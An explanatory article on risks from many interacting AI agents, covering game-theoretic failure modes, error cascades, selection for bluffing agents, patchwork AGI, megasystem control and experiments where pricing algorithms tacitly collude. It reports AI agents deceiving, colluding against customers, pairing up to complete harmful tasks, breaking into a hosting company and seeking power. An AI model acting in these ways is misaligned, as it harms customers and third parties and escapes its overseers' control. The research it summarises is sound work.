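# Risks from many interacting AI systems: deception, collusion, concentration of power and social fragmentation

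## The claim and the terms it uses

Multi-agent risk is the possibility that AI systems that behave acceptably one at a time cause harm when many of them interact with one another and with people. Computer scientists have studied groups of interacting programs for decades. The worry took its present form around 2020 and became more pressing as companies began to sell AI systems that buy things, write and run code, and send messages for their users. The broad version of the claim is that large numbers of these systems can behave in ways nobody designed or foresaw, and that this could lead to deception, collusion, concentrated power and a fragmented society.

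*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that illustrates the central idea. The researchers gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training on traffic rules. One copy learned an American rule that drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other learned an Indian rule that they move left. A separate model described in words simulated scenes of a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up from behind, and each "driver" then chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. A run failed if the moves clashed and blocked the ambulance. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned GPT-3.5 models.

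GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers warn that their set-up left out the complex sensors and continuous steering of a real car, so the 31 failures are not evidence about how present systems behave. The experiment still illustrates a logical point, which is that two models can each follow a good rule and fail when paired. An examiner who tested either model on its own country's roads would have had no reason to fail it for yielding to the wrong side. Anyone who compared the two rulebooks would have predicted the jam without an experiment, but that person has to know which two rulebooks are going to meet. With thousands of systems from different makers, it is much less clear that anybody will.

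### The argument in steps

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, messages or transactions. A travel assistant that compares flights, buys the ticket and reschedules a conflicting dentist's appointment is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests a flight is not. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the traveller. A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents, with or without people among them, whose actions affect one another. A *swarm* is a large group of agents that divides work and shares information without step-by-step human direction.

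*Emergent behaviour is* group behaviour that nobody designed any member to produce and that tests of single members do not reveal. For example, a motorway jam can form without an accident when each driver brakes slightly harder than the car in front. Quantity alone does not make behaviour emergent. If a thousand agents each send one junk message, a test of one agent would have revealed that behaviour.

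With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People and companies deploy many AI agents. (Fact.)
2. The agents react to one another and to people. (Fact in some fields, such as pricing and trading; a prediction for most of daily life.)
3. Tests of single agents do not reveal how the group will behave. (Fact in particular cases; a prediction as a general rule.)
4. Some of the group's behaviours harm people. (Fact for limited harms; a prediction for harms to society as a whole.)
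5. Safety tests mostly examine one system at a time. (Fact, though one that could change quickly.)
6. Therefore serious harm can arrive without any warning from the tests. (Prediction.)

The claim about deployment has become outdated fastest. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "relatively rare", and the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its announcement of their work, that most of the dynamics they feared had not yet emerged. By July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported the following month.

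There is better evidence than the driving experiment that testing models one at a time misses what groups can do. Hammond and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2024), who found that two models used together completed a harmful coding task 43% of the time, while single models completed it less than 3% of the time. A person directed the work, so the result does not show that agents would team up unprompted. It does show that two models that each pass a safety test alone can fail it when used together.

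In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety of AI agents, up from two in 2023. Multi-agent risk is one of their ten categories of danger, and they argue that nobody can predict it from single-agent evaluations. They also ran twelve models through four benchmarks, which covered other dangers, and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which chance alone could easily produce. A good score on one of these single-agent benchmarks is therefore weak evidence even about how a model will do on another.

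Someone could accept everything marked as fact here and still expect the harms to be small, local and easy to repair. People mostly disagree about how often groups of AI systems will behave in ways their developers didn't expect, and how serious the results will be.

### The four outcomes

*Deception* means causing another party to hold a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. A seller deceives a buyer by winding back a car's mileage, but not by misremembering it. Saying that a machine has a goal need not imply that it has an inner life. Hammond and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ascribe goals to a system only when doing so helps to predict what it will do.

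*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms a third party or defeats a rule meant to keep them apart, as when two petrol stations agree to keep their prices high. It is *tacit collusion* if the agents sustain it by reacting to each other, without any agreement or message, as when each owner watches the sign across the road and has learned that the other will match any cut within the hour. Collusion is hard to separate from acceptable cooperation, because cooperation between agents is usually what their owners want. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, reports that Idowu and colleagues (2026) list this "boundary problem" among the open challenges in preventing collusion. Intent doesn't help much in making the distinction, since it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything.

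*Concentration of power* means that a few people, firms or systems gain the ability to decide outcomes for many people. An example is a town where one company owns the factory, most of the housing and the newspaper.

*Social fragmentation* is the loss of shared facts, trust and common institutions between groups in a society. For example, two neighbours who follow different news may no longer agree on whether the last election was honest. *Homogenisation* means that beliefs or behaviour become more alike because many people or agents rely on the same models, as when students who use the same chatbot hand in nearly identical essays. These are opposite effects, so evidence that AI makes people more alike does not by itself show that it drives them apart.

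### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues give the fullest taxonomy of the subject. They identify three *failure modes*, based on the agents' objectives and what people want from the agents.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as in the case of the blocked ambulance. Conflict occurs when agents fail to cooperate even though their goals, while different, leave room for mutual gain. In technical terms, another possible outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake, and a town where every diner's assistant books a table at every restaurant and cancels all but one at the last minute. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

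General progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another, although it could still happen when decisions must be made in a split second. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because these failures come from the systems' goals. The experiment that illustrates the argument most simply is an example of miscoordination, the failure its designers worry about least in the long run.

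They then list seven *risk factors*, conditions that can bring about any of these failures more or less regardless of what the agents want:

- Information asymmetries: one party knows something that another does not. The used-car seller knows about the gearbox, the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, and a sale that would have suited both falls through.
- Network effects: small changes in the members or in their connections alter the whole. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles over and over in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could still answer correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though nobody had asked for a falsehood.
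- Selection pressures: a trait spreads because people copy, keep or buy the systems that have it more often. If firms keep whichever negotiating agent beats its rivals, they may end up with aggressive ones.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter a runaway loop. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook.
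- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss good bargains, while agents that can bind themselves can also issue threats that no one is able to call off.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has, in the way that a termite colony builds a mound.
- Multi-agent security: some attacks need many agents, and others spread from one agent to the next.

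Every heading on this list has at least one case study except emergent agency, which Hammond and colleagues call speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no case of it among advanced AI agents. Yet emergent agency, in which a group has a goal of its own, is probably what many readers picture first when they hear of AI systems acting together.

The four outcomes belong to different parts of this taxonomy. Collusion is itself a failure mode. Deception comes under information asymmetries, since an agent with private knowledge and its own interests has a reason to mislead other agents as well as people. Concentration of power and social fragmentation appear only near the end, among the ethical implications. Hammond and colleagues use "agentic inequality" to describe the prospect that people with stronger or more agents out-negotiate and exploit everyone else. Under "epistemic destabilisation"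 they describe a user with two recommendation agents, one for news and one for social media. Each adapts to opinions the other has already helped to shape, and the user's views harden faster than they would with either agent alone.

The terms "concentration of power" and "social fragmentation" both fit only loosely. Unequal agents could leave power spread over millions of well-equipped households, which would be unfair but not concentrated, and hardening opinions are only one part of social fragmentation. An experimenter can watch two agents collude or deceive in an afternoon, whereas power and social trust shift over years and for many reasons besides AI. All thirteen case studies fall under the failure modes and risk factors, and none under the ethical implications.

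Later writers have divided the subject differently. *Institutional AI* describes a scheme by Bisconti and colleagues that sorts collective risks into micro, meso and macro levels. The central observation is still that a group can fail even when every member follows its local rules.

### Where the argument came from

The argument predates the agents it now describes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how AI could lead to human extinction and observed that most safety research considered one person delegating to one machine. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that this arrangement would not last. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, the creators may disagree over its use, and sellers and rivals will have strong reasons to copy it. Critch and Krueger left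 open whether people would cope, and recommended preparing anyway. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, as a reason for hope, and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices, as a reason for concern. Six months later, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, asked how AI could help people and machines find arrangements that leave them jointly better off. They named four abilities this would take (understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions), and one of their illustrations was a self-driving car that must learn which side of the road the locals use. They also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce. Three of this group, Edward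 Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, later joined the team behind the 2025 taxonomy, which focused on failures of cooperation, made unwanted cooperation a separate category, and drew on computer security and the study of complex systems.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can show whether a group of well-behaved agents can go wrong, and through which formal mechanisms, but not how often. Laboratory experiments put current models in a market, against a rival or on a shared task, and test whether they collude, deceive or fail under conditions the experimenter chose. Simulated societies use larger populations and longer periods to study what builds up over time, but their results are only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. Price and trading records can show whether real customers paid more, although most of the algorithms involved are far simpler than today's agents.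 Incident reports and logs from live networks record individual cases of what agents have done outside planned studies. For fragmentation, the most direct evidence comes from studies of people, which can measure whether dealing with AI systems changes what someone believes and whom they trust. Concentration of power is the hardest to observe before it happens, so researchers rely on scenarios, bargaining tests and expert judgement, which can at most show which routes to it are plausible.

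## Theory: how a group of well-behaved agents can go wrong

### Loyal agents and a bad result

Suppose two farms draw on the same well, and each farmer lets an AI agent run the pumps. If both agents hold back, each farm earns 3. If one agent pumps hard while the other holds back, the first agent's farm earns 5 and the other farm earns nothing. If both pump hard, the well runs low and each farm earns 1.

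| Earnings (farm A, farm B) | Agent B holds back | Agent B pumps hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent A pumps hard | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent A cannot control agent B, so it considers what to do in each case. If B holds back, A earns 5 by pumping hard and 3 by holding back. If B pumps hard, A earns 1 by pumping hard and 0 by holding back. Pumping hard is better either way. Agent B faces the same payoffs, so both pump hard and each farm earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent disobeyed its farmer, lied or made a mistake. A farmer who inspected only their own agent would find that it had made the best choice available to it.

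*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem. In a *delegation game*, every principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A *control* failure occurs when an agent does not do what its principal would want. A *cooperation* failure occurs when agents do badly together, even if each one serves its principal well. Either failure can result from a lack of *alignment*, meaning that preferences differ, or a lack of *capabilities*, meaning that somebody isn't competent enough.

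In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so two self-interested cars both take it and get 3 each. Sending one car by the beach would raise the average to 4, but that car would get only 2, so it has no incentive to take that road. This is a cooperation failure, whereas it would be a control failure if a car took the motorway when its passenger wanted the sea view.

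Sourbut and Hammond's group proved that perfect control guarantees very little about the result. Perfectly loyal, perfectly competent agents can lose almost everything they could have had, even in a game with a single equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone). The farm game is an example if each farm gets 100 when both agents show restraint and 1 when both pump hard, and if, when only one pumps hard, its farm gets 101 and the other gets 0. Each agent then gains one unit by pumping hard, whatever the other does, so both do it and each farm gets 1 instead of 100.

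Giving agents similar preferences does not always help, as a standard puzzle called the traveller's dilemma shows. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their interests are almost the same, since both want the lower number to be high. But the best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and perfect reasoners undercut each other all the way down to 2. When the bonus is small, people usually name high numbers, which is a good reason to be cautious about any theorem that assumes flawless calculation. However, Sourbut and colleagues also proved that in some games, tiny errors by each agent can compound until a group that would have got the best possible result gets nearly the worst. They add that in many games errors do much less harm.

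The theory leaves out some obvious remedies. Its principals cannot act, whereas real farmers can talk to each other or switch off a pump. The agents might also change the game. If they could sign a contract with a fine of 3 for pumping hard, a lone hard pumper would earn 2 instead of 5, and holding back would become the better choice in every case. Sourbut and colleagues accept that defection is the only sensible move in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents that were better at cooperating would not be in one. The theory cannot show how often deployed agents face such games or how often they can get out of them.

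### When the same agents keep meeting

Now suppose the two pumping agents meet every day. Let δ (delta) be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's earnings relative to today's, from 0 (tomorrow's don't count) to 1 (they count equally). Suppose each agent holds back until the other pumps hard, then pumps hard forever.

An agent that keeps holding back earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that breaks ranks earns 5 today and 1 on every later day, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well when

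3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 on every later day, and when δ is 0.5, all the later days together count as much as today.

This is good for the farms, but the same arithmetic applies to two petrol stations. For them, "holding back" means keeping prices high, "pumping hard" means undercutting, and the threshold determines when tacit collusion can last. Customers, who are not included in the table, pay the higher prices.

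The threshold is also easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers who reprice daily give tomorrow's profit a weight of about 0.9997 relative to today's. More sellers raise the threshold, but even ten sellers would meet it. If equal sellers share a fixed profit, and one that undercuts the others takes all of it for a day before a price war eliminates everyone's profit, the required weight is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Impatience will therefore rarely prevent collusion between fast pricing programs.

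Slow detection and a high turnover of agents are more serious obstacles. In the two-player game, if a cheat goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, cooperation lasts only when δᵏ is at least one half. Suppose that each day there is a one-in-twenty chance that an owner replaces one of the agents, ending the arrangement. The weight on tomorrow, δ, then falls to about 0.95, and collusion survives only if each side spots a price cut within 13 days. Software that reads a rival's price every few minutes would detect the cut well within that time.

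However, meeting the threshold means only that collusion could last once it existed. Undercutting every day is also an equilibrium, at any value of δ, and the theory does not explain why two agents would settle on the high price rather than the low one. Market experiments can test whether learning agents reach the high price by themselves.

### Feedback between agents

Two pricing rules, with no strategy behind them, are enough to produce a price like the biology textbook's $24 million. In a version with round numbers, one program always sets its price 0.2% below its rival's, to look cheaper. The other always sets its price 27% above its rival's, perhaps because its owner has better customer reviews. Each round, in which both programs adjust once, multiplies the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.267. A book that starts at $100 passes $1,000 in the tenth round and reaches $24 million after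 about 52.

Each rule is harmless against a seller whose price is fixed. If that price is $100, one program sets its price at $99.80 and the other at $127, and neither changes it again. When the programs respond to each other, each round multiplies their prices by the product of the two factors. Prices rise without limit if the product is above 1 and fall toward zero if it is below 1. Two programs that each undercut the other by 1% would halve the price in about 35 rounds. Each owner knew only one of the two rules. An upper limit on either program's price would have prevented the episode.

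In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin use feedback to sort group behaviour in general. They use Jochen Fromm's classification and ask which of its types could threaten a large part of society.

| Type | How the whole affects its parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | No feedback | A mechanical clock; waves on water |
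| IIa | Reinforcing and restraining feedback balance out | People correct AI-written web pages before new models train on them |
| IIb | Feedback pushes one way only | Models train on one another's uncorrected errors |
| III | Many loops at once, some quick and some slow | A social media platform with hostile camps |
| IV | Entirely new kinds of system appear | The origin of life or culture |

They set aside type I, because it covers only fixed machinery and passive matter, and type IV, because they know of no example among AI agents. They expect most trouble from type IIb, and from type III when its restraining loops are too weak. The two type II examples are the most useful part of the scheme, because the same models and the same web lead to opposite results depending on whether somebody corrects the errors in between. But their rule for telling the two apart is too simple. They count feedback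 that only restrains as unstable, yet a thermostat uses only restraining feedback and keeps a room's temperature steady.

They draw on these types and on earlier studies to identify nine risks. One is falling quality, as in the web example. The others are echo chambers, unpredictable evolution, control of many agents by a few, too little communication, coupling so strong that errors spread, misuse of shared resources, oversensitivity to changes in other agents' behaviour, and unsafe groups made of safe members. The list is a helpful checklist for designers, but it does not rank the risks or estimate how likely they are. The remedies for two of the risks also conflict, since cutting communication to weaken the coupling could leave agents with too little of it.

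Darius and colleagues also give one of the few step-by-step accounts of how interacting agents could lead to social fragmentation. An agent in a welfare office marks people from a certain neighbourhood as likely to commit fraud. Agents in other offices adopt the label, and their agreement looks like confirmation, although it comes from shared data and similar design. The offices then check that neighbourhood more often. If 5% of claims contain an error everywhere, but officials check 1,000 claims in this neighbourhood and 100 in another, they will find about 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. A system that learns from these counts will treat the label as correct. People who tire of the checks stop applying, the system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, budgets shrink, and the residents lose faith in the state.

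Each step is plausible, and some have happened. The Dutch government used a fraud-detection system called SyRI only in poor districts, and residents there reported feeling like second-class citizens. But SyRI and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which Darius and colleagues also cite, were each a single system run by officials. They are good evidence that opaque automated decisions can destroy trust, but it is still a conjecture that a network of agents would do so without anyone designing it to.

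### How errors spread

Suppose each agent in a group passes its work to five others, and one agent picks up a false statement, such as a wrong dosage or a fake supplier's address. If each recipient accepts the error with probability 0.15, a mistaken agent misleads 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 others on average. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the error reaches about four agents in total before it dies out. If the probability is 0.25, a mistaken agent misleads 1.25 others on average. An average of 87 agents are then newly misled in the 20th round, and over 800 in the 30th. A modest difference in how carefully each agent checks its inputs can therefore determine whether an error dies out or spreads widely.

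Even at 0.25, chance alone stops about 55% of such errors, usually within the first few steps, though averages don't show this. A tester who released one error into the network and saw it vanish would therefore have learned very little.

The calculation assumes that all agents are equally likely to accept an error, which is false when some are copies of a model with a particular weakness. Suppose one model has a blind spot that makes its copies accept a certain error three times in four, while all other models reject it. If a fifth of all agents use this model and work passes between agents at random, the average chance of acceptance is 0.15. Each mistaken agent then misleads 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 others on average, so the error dies out. But if a company builds all its agents on this model and they pass work to one another, each mistaken agent misleads 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 others, and the error spreads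 within the company. A survey of the whole population would miss this because the average chance of acceptance would still be 0.15.

Using similar models as reviewers also weakens safeguards. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error one time in a thousand. If they share the same blind spots, they all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Real models will fall between these extremes, and where they fall determines how much the extra reviewers help. Darius and colleagues describe another source of shared failure, in which agents that trust each other's judgement copy mistakes they would not have made alone.

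If designers made each receiving agent check its inputs well enough to reject half the errors it now accepts, 0.25 would fall to 0.125, and the epidemic would die out instead of growing.

### Selection

Selection pressure can also make bluffing the norm without any customer wanting that outcome. Suppose 1 in 100 negotiating agents bluffs, and bluffers attract users faster than honest agents do, so that the ratio of bluffers to honest agents grows by 10% each round. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 rounds. After another 48 rounds, bluffers make up about 99% of the population.

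These 48 rounds take less than a year if companies reconsider their agents every week, but 48 years if they do so once a year, which gives regulators time to notice. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 460 rounds instead of 48.

Selection can also make everyone worse off. When agents from a large population are paired at random to play the farm game, hard pumpers earn more on average than agents that hold back, whatever the mix, so hard pumping spreads. But the population's average earnings fall from 3 when nobody pumps hard to 2.25 when half of the agents do, and to 1 when everyone does.

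Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour systems that deceive people and gain power. The philosopher Schneider, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), argued that the evolution of AI networks is "not a Darwinian process", since market forces, computing costs and regulation drive it. The two positions are closer than they look, because selection requires only that traits differ, that copies keep them, and that owners copy some systems more than others, and markets can supply all three conditions. Schneider's point still matters because people can change the terms of a market, unlike the terms of survival in the wild.

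In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe one such case. Safety checks take computing power and time, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates for which buyers would pay extra. In the earlier arithmetic, if carelessness brings a 10% advantage and a certificate brings 15%, careful agents gain ground by about 4.5% a round. But they acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate the risk of a complex task beforehand, so a certificate might reward agents that only look careful.

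The general argument is weak because it assumes that a harmful trait's advantage stays constant. Bluffing works less well once everyone expects it, and customers may switch away from agents with a bad reputation. Experiments with rival agents can begin to test whether competition rewards deceit, but no one has measured how much advantage any harmful trait has in the market as a whole.

### Abilities that only the group has

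A group of agents could also be more capable than any of its members. Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself, rather than in a single system that one company builds and tests.

They illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A receives the job and splits it up. Agent B searches for news and company filings, C extracts revenue and income figures, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A assembles the result. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough such specialists, and a way for agents to find and hire one another, the network might come to handle as wide a range of tasks as a human can.

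Their case for expecting this is mainly economic. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents and connect them. Common standards for communication between agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and develop slowly. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could become dense very quickly, possibly faster than anyone builds safeguards. A better coordinating agent might even increase what the network can do in a single step, by making good use of skills the other agents already had.

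One of their premises is out of date. In 2025 they wrote that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By May 2026 METR, which measures this, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. One good agent with the right tools could also easily handle the steps of the financial report. The more general single systems become, the less likely it is that a patchwork of specialists will reach general capability first. But the economic argument does not depend on which comes first, since specialists may remain cheaper even when a general system exists.

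A patchwork AGI may arrive unnoticed because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also concede that there may never be a clear moment of arrival. A network that includes people would still count, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

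Schneider gives people a larger role. Her Global Brain Argument runs as follows:

1. AI keeps improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These are either superintelligent, meaning better than humans at everything, or "savants", meaning far better at some things and clearly worse at others.
2. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain: a worldwide, integrated network that adapts as a whole and includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
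3. People become nodes in it, giving information to the network and receiving feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the opening premise already true, because today's chatbots are savants. She also considers the premise about people already true, since anyone who scrolls a social media feed both trains the algorithm and responds to it. She is unsure whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if present trends continue.

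The argument is logically valid, but its conclusion is less dramatic than its name suggests. By her definition, a company's suite of connected services could qualify as a "leashed in" global brain while the company remained in full control. Being part of one might mean little more than having an email account and a phone. The premise about the network is also hard to test, because she allows that a global brain could have hidden capacities. If a network that shows no sign of being a global brain might still be one, no observation counts against the claim. The signs that Tomašev's group lists, by contrast, can at least be looked for.

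The more important part of her paper is the *AI Megasystem Control Problem*, an idea she developed with Kyle Kilian. The traditional control problem is about one system that outwits its makers. A megasystem consists of services from many companies and governments, which never designed them to work together and often designed them to compete. Each maker can correct its own product, but none has the authority or information to correct the whole system. Schneider says that studying one chatbot to understand the megasystem is like studying one bird to understand a flock. She also describes a "network identification problem", in which one app can belong to several networks at once, some of them secret, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a system begins and ends.

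Her evidence that megasystems would seek power is thin. She relies on a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI's agents learned to hoard objects and use them against the other team. OpenAI had trained those agents to win the game, and hoarding objects helped them win. The experiment shows that competing agents find strategies their designers did not foresee, but it gives little reason to expect a collection of search engines and chatbots to start seeking power. The gap in authority that she describes would be a problem even if the megasystem never sought power and only made mistakes.

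### From "unpredictable" to "dangerous"

A group's behaviour is often unpredictable or dangerous without being both, but many accounts of multi-agent risk move quickly from the first claim to the second. Schneider, for example, expects unforeseen behaviour from such a complex system and soon afterwards speaks of grave risks. The ruin of the two farms is entirely predictable from the table of earnings. The textbook's $24 million price surprised everyone but harmed hardly anybody, because nobody would pay it. A similar loop between share-trading programs, such as the one that contributed to the flash crash of 2010, can cost people money within minutes. How much harm a loop does depends on what the agents control and how quickly someone can stop them.

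This kind of emergence can also be easier to predict than the word suggests. Schneider uses David Chalmers's notion of *weak emergence*, in which facts about the whole are unexpected given the rules that govern the parts. Her argument does not require *strong emergence*, in which nobody could deduce those facts from the rules even in principle. Researchers who know the rules can simulate a weakly emergent system and see what happens. Thomas Schelling did this for housing decades ago and showed that a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce sharply divided cities.

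*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as the standard method for AI safety. Researchers would pick a harm, such as collusion or a cascade of false beliefs, and write down the exact conditions they suspect of causing it: who can see whose messages, in what order agents act, and what they remember. They would then try to produce the harm in a simulation, changing one condition at a time to find the point at which it appears. Listing possible harms cannot locate this point, and neither can observing live networks, where too many things change at once. Because people design the rules of interaction, they can remove a condition that turns out to cause harm.

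As Pierucci and colleagues recognise, producing a pattern in a simulation proves that certain conditions are enough to cause it, but not that they caused it in the real world. To show that, researchers have to compare the simulation with records from real systems. This comparison is already difficult, and language models make it harder because their output is opaque and partly random.

Large groups can be easier to predict than their members. Suppose 10,000 agents each decide whether to buy a share, and each is as likely to buy as not. No single choice can be predicted, but if the agents decide independently, the number of buyers will almost always fall between 4,900 and 5,100. But with a correlation of just 0.1 between any two agents' choices, the typical deviation from 5,000 grows from 50 buyers to almost 1,600. The stability of a group therefore depends largely on how many of its agents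 run on the same model or react to the same signal, which makes homogenisation a risk to stability as well as to the variety of opinion.

Interaction can also correct mistakes. If three agents each answer a question correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. Keeping agents apart can also cause problems. Darius and colleagues describe experiments by Altmann and colleagues in which two agents had to collect items in a simple grid world and could not communicate. The agents chased each other instead of dividing up the area, and in another layout they blocked each other in a narrow passage.

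Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful model. People can log, slow down or close the channels that carry messages and payments between agents, whereas nobody can read a large model's reasoning with confidence. The researchers propose markets sealed off from critical systems, with verified identities for agents, deposits that an agent forfeits if it causes harm, and automatic halts when activity surges. They acknowledge that a sealed market is of little use until its agents can affect the outside world, and that agents acting in large enough numbers would overwhelm the people meant to approve their decisions.

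Their hope and Schneider's fear depend on different assumptions about who, if anyone, owns the places where agents meet. If most agents meet in places that somebody runs, the owner can see both pricing rules, count how often errors pass from one agent to the next, and find out how many participants are copies of one model. If they meet on the open internet, each company holds the records of its own agents and nobody can combine them, so even a harm that is simple to calculate could come as a surprise.

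## Market experiments on collusion between AI agents

Theory shows that tacit collusion between pricing programs could last, but not how the programs would arrive at high prices. Economists study this by simulating small markets. In each round, every seller sets a price, and a formula divides the customers among the sellers. Each seller then sees everyone's prices and its own profit before the next round. In the standard version, the sellers cannot send messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

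To score the result, experimenters first calculate two benchmarks. The *competitive profit* is what each seller earns when every seller sets its best price for a single round, given the prices of the others. The *monopoly profit* is what each would earn if one owner set all the prices. The score is the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

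If sellers would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and they earn 18, their profit gain is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8, or 80%. A score of 0 usually means that the sellers are competing, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist. But the score measures profits rather than prices, so it can also be 0 when every customer overpays. This happens when sellers charge so far above the monopoly price that they lose enough customers to bring their profits back down to the competitive level.

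### Sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. In the main version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. They choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93.

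Each seller uses *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 scores. A score estimates the total profit, now and later, that will follow from choosing that price. After each round the program updates one score:

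new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, set to 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on the future, set to 0.95. Suppose the old score is 5, the seller earns 0.3, and the best score in the situation it now faces is 5.2. The bracket comes to 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036. The score rises slightly because the price did slightly better than its old score implied.

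The programs also have to experiment to learn what other prices earn. At first they always choose at random. After 100,000 rounds they still do so about two-thirds of the time, and after a million about 2% of the time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally stopped a session once neither program's choices had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

The two sellers reached an average profit gain of 85%. The gain stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

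High prices could still result from sellers failing to discover that undercutting is profitable, which economists would not call collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where collusion made no sense. Programs that gave little weight to future profits (δ of 0.35) had a profit gain of only 16%, not much above the 12% that the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. Programs with no memory, which could not react to a price cut, also gained little.

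Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cheat by charging, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Both programs then followed their own rules again. The rival responded by cutting its price, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. The cheater kept its own price low too, and the pair usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cheater lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

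### Punishment or habit

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern of price cut and return as punishment followed by renewed cooperation. Other researchers doubt this, because prices may return to a stable level after any disturbance without one program punishing another. Den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that pricing rules with no punishment scheme can produce the same pattern. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that programs that experiment too little can end up with high prices that only look collusive.

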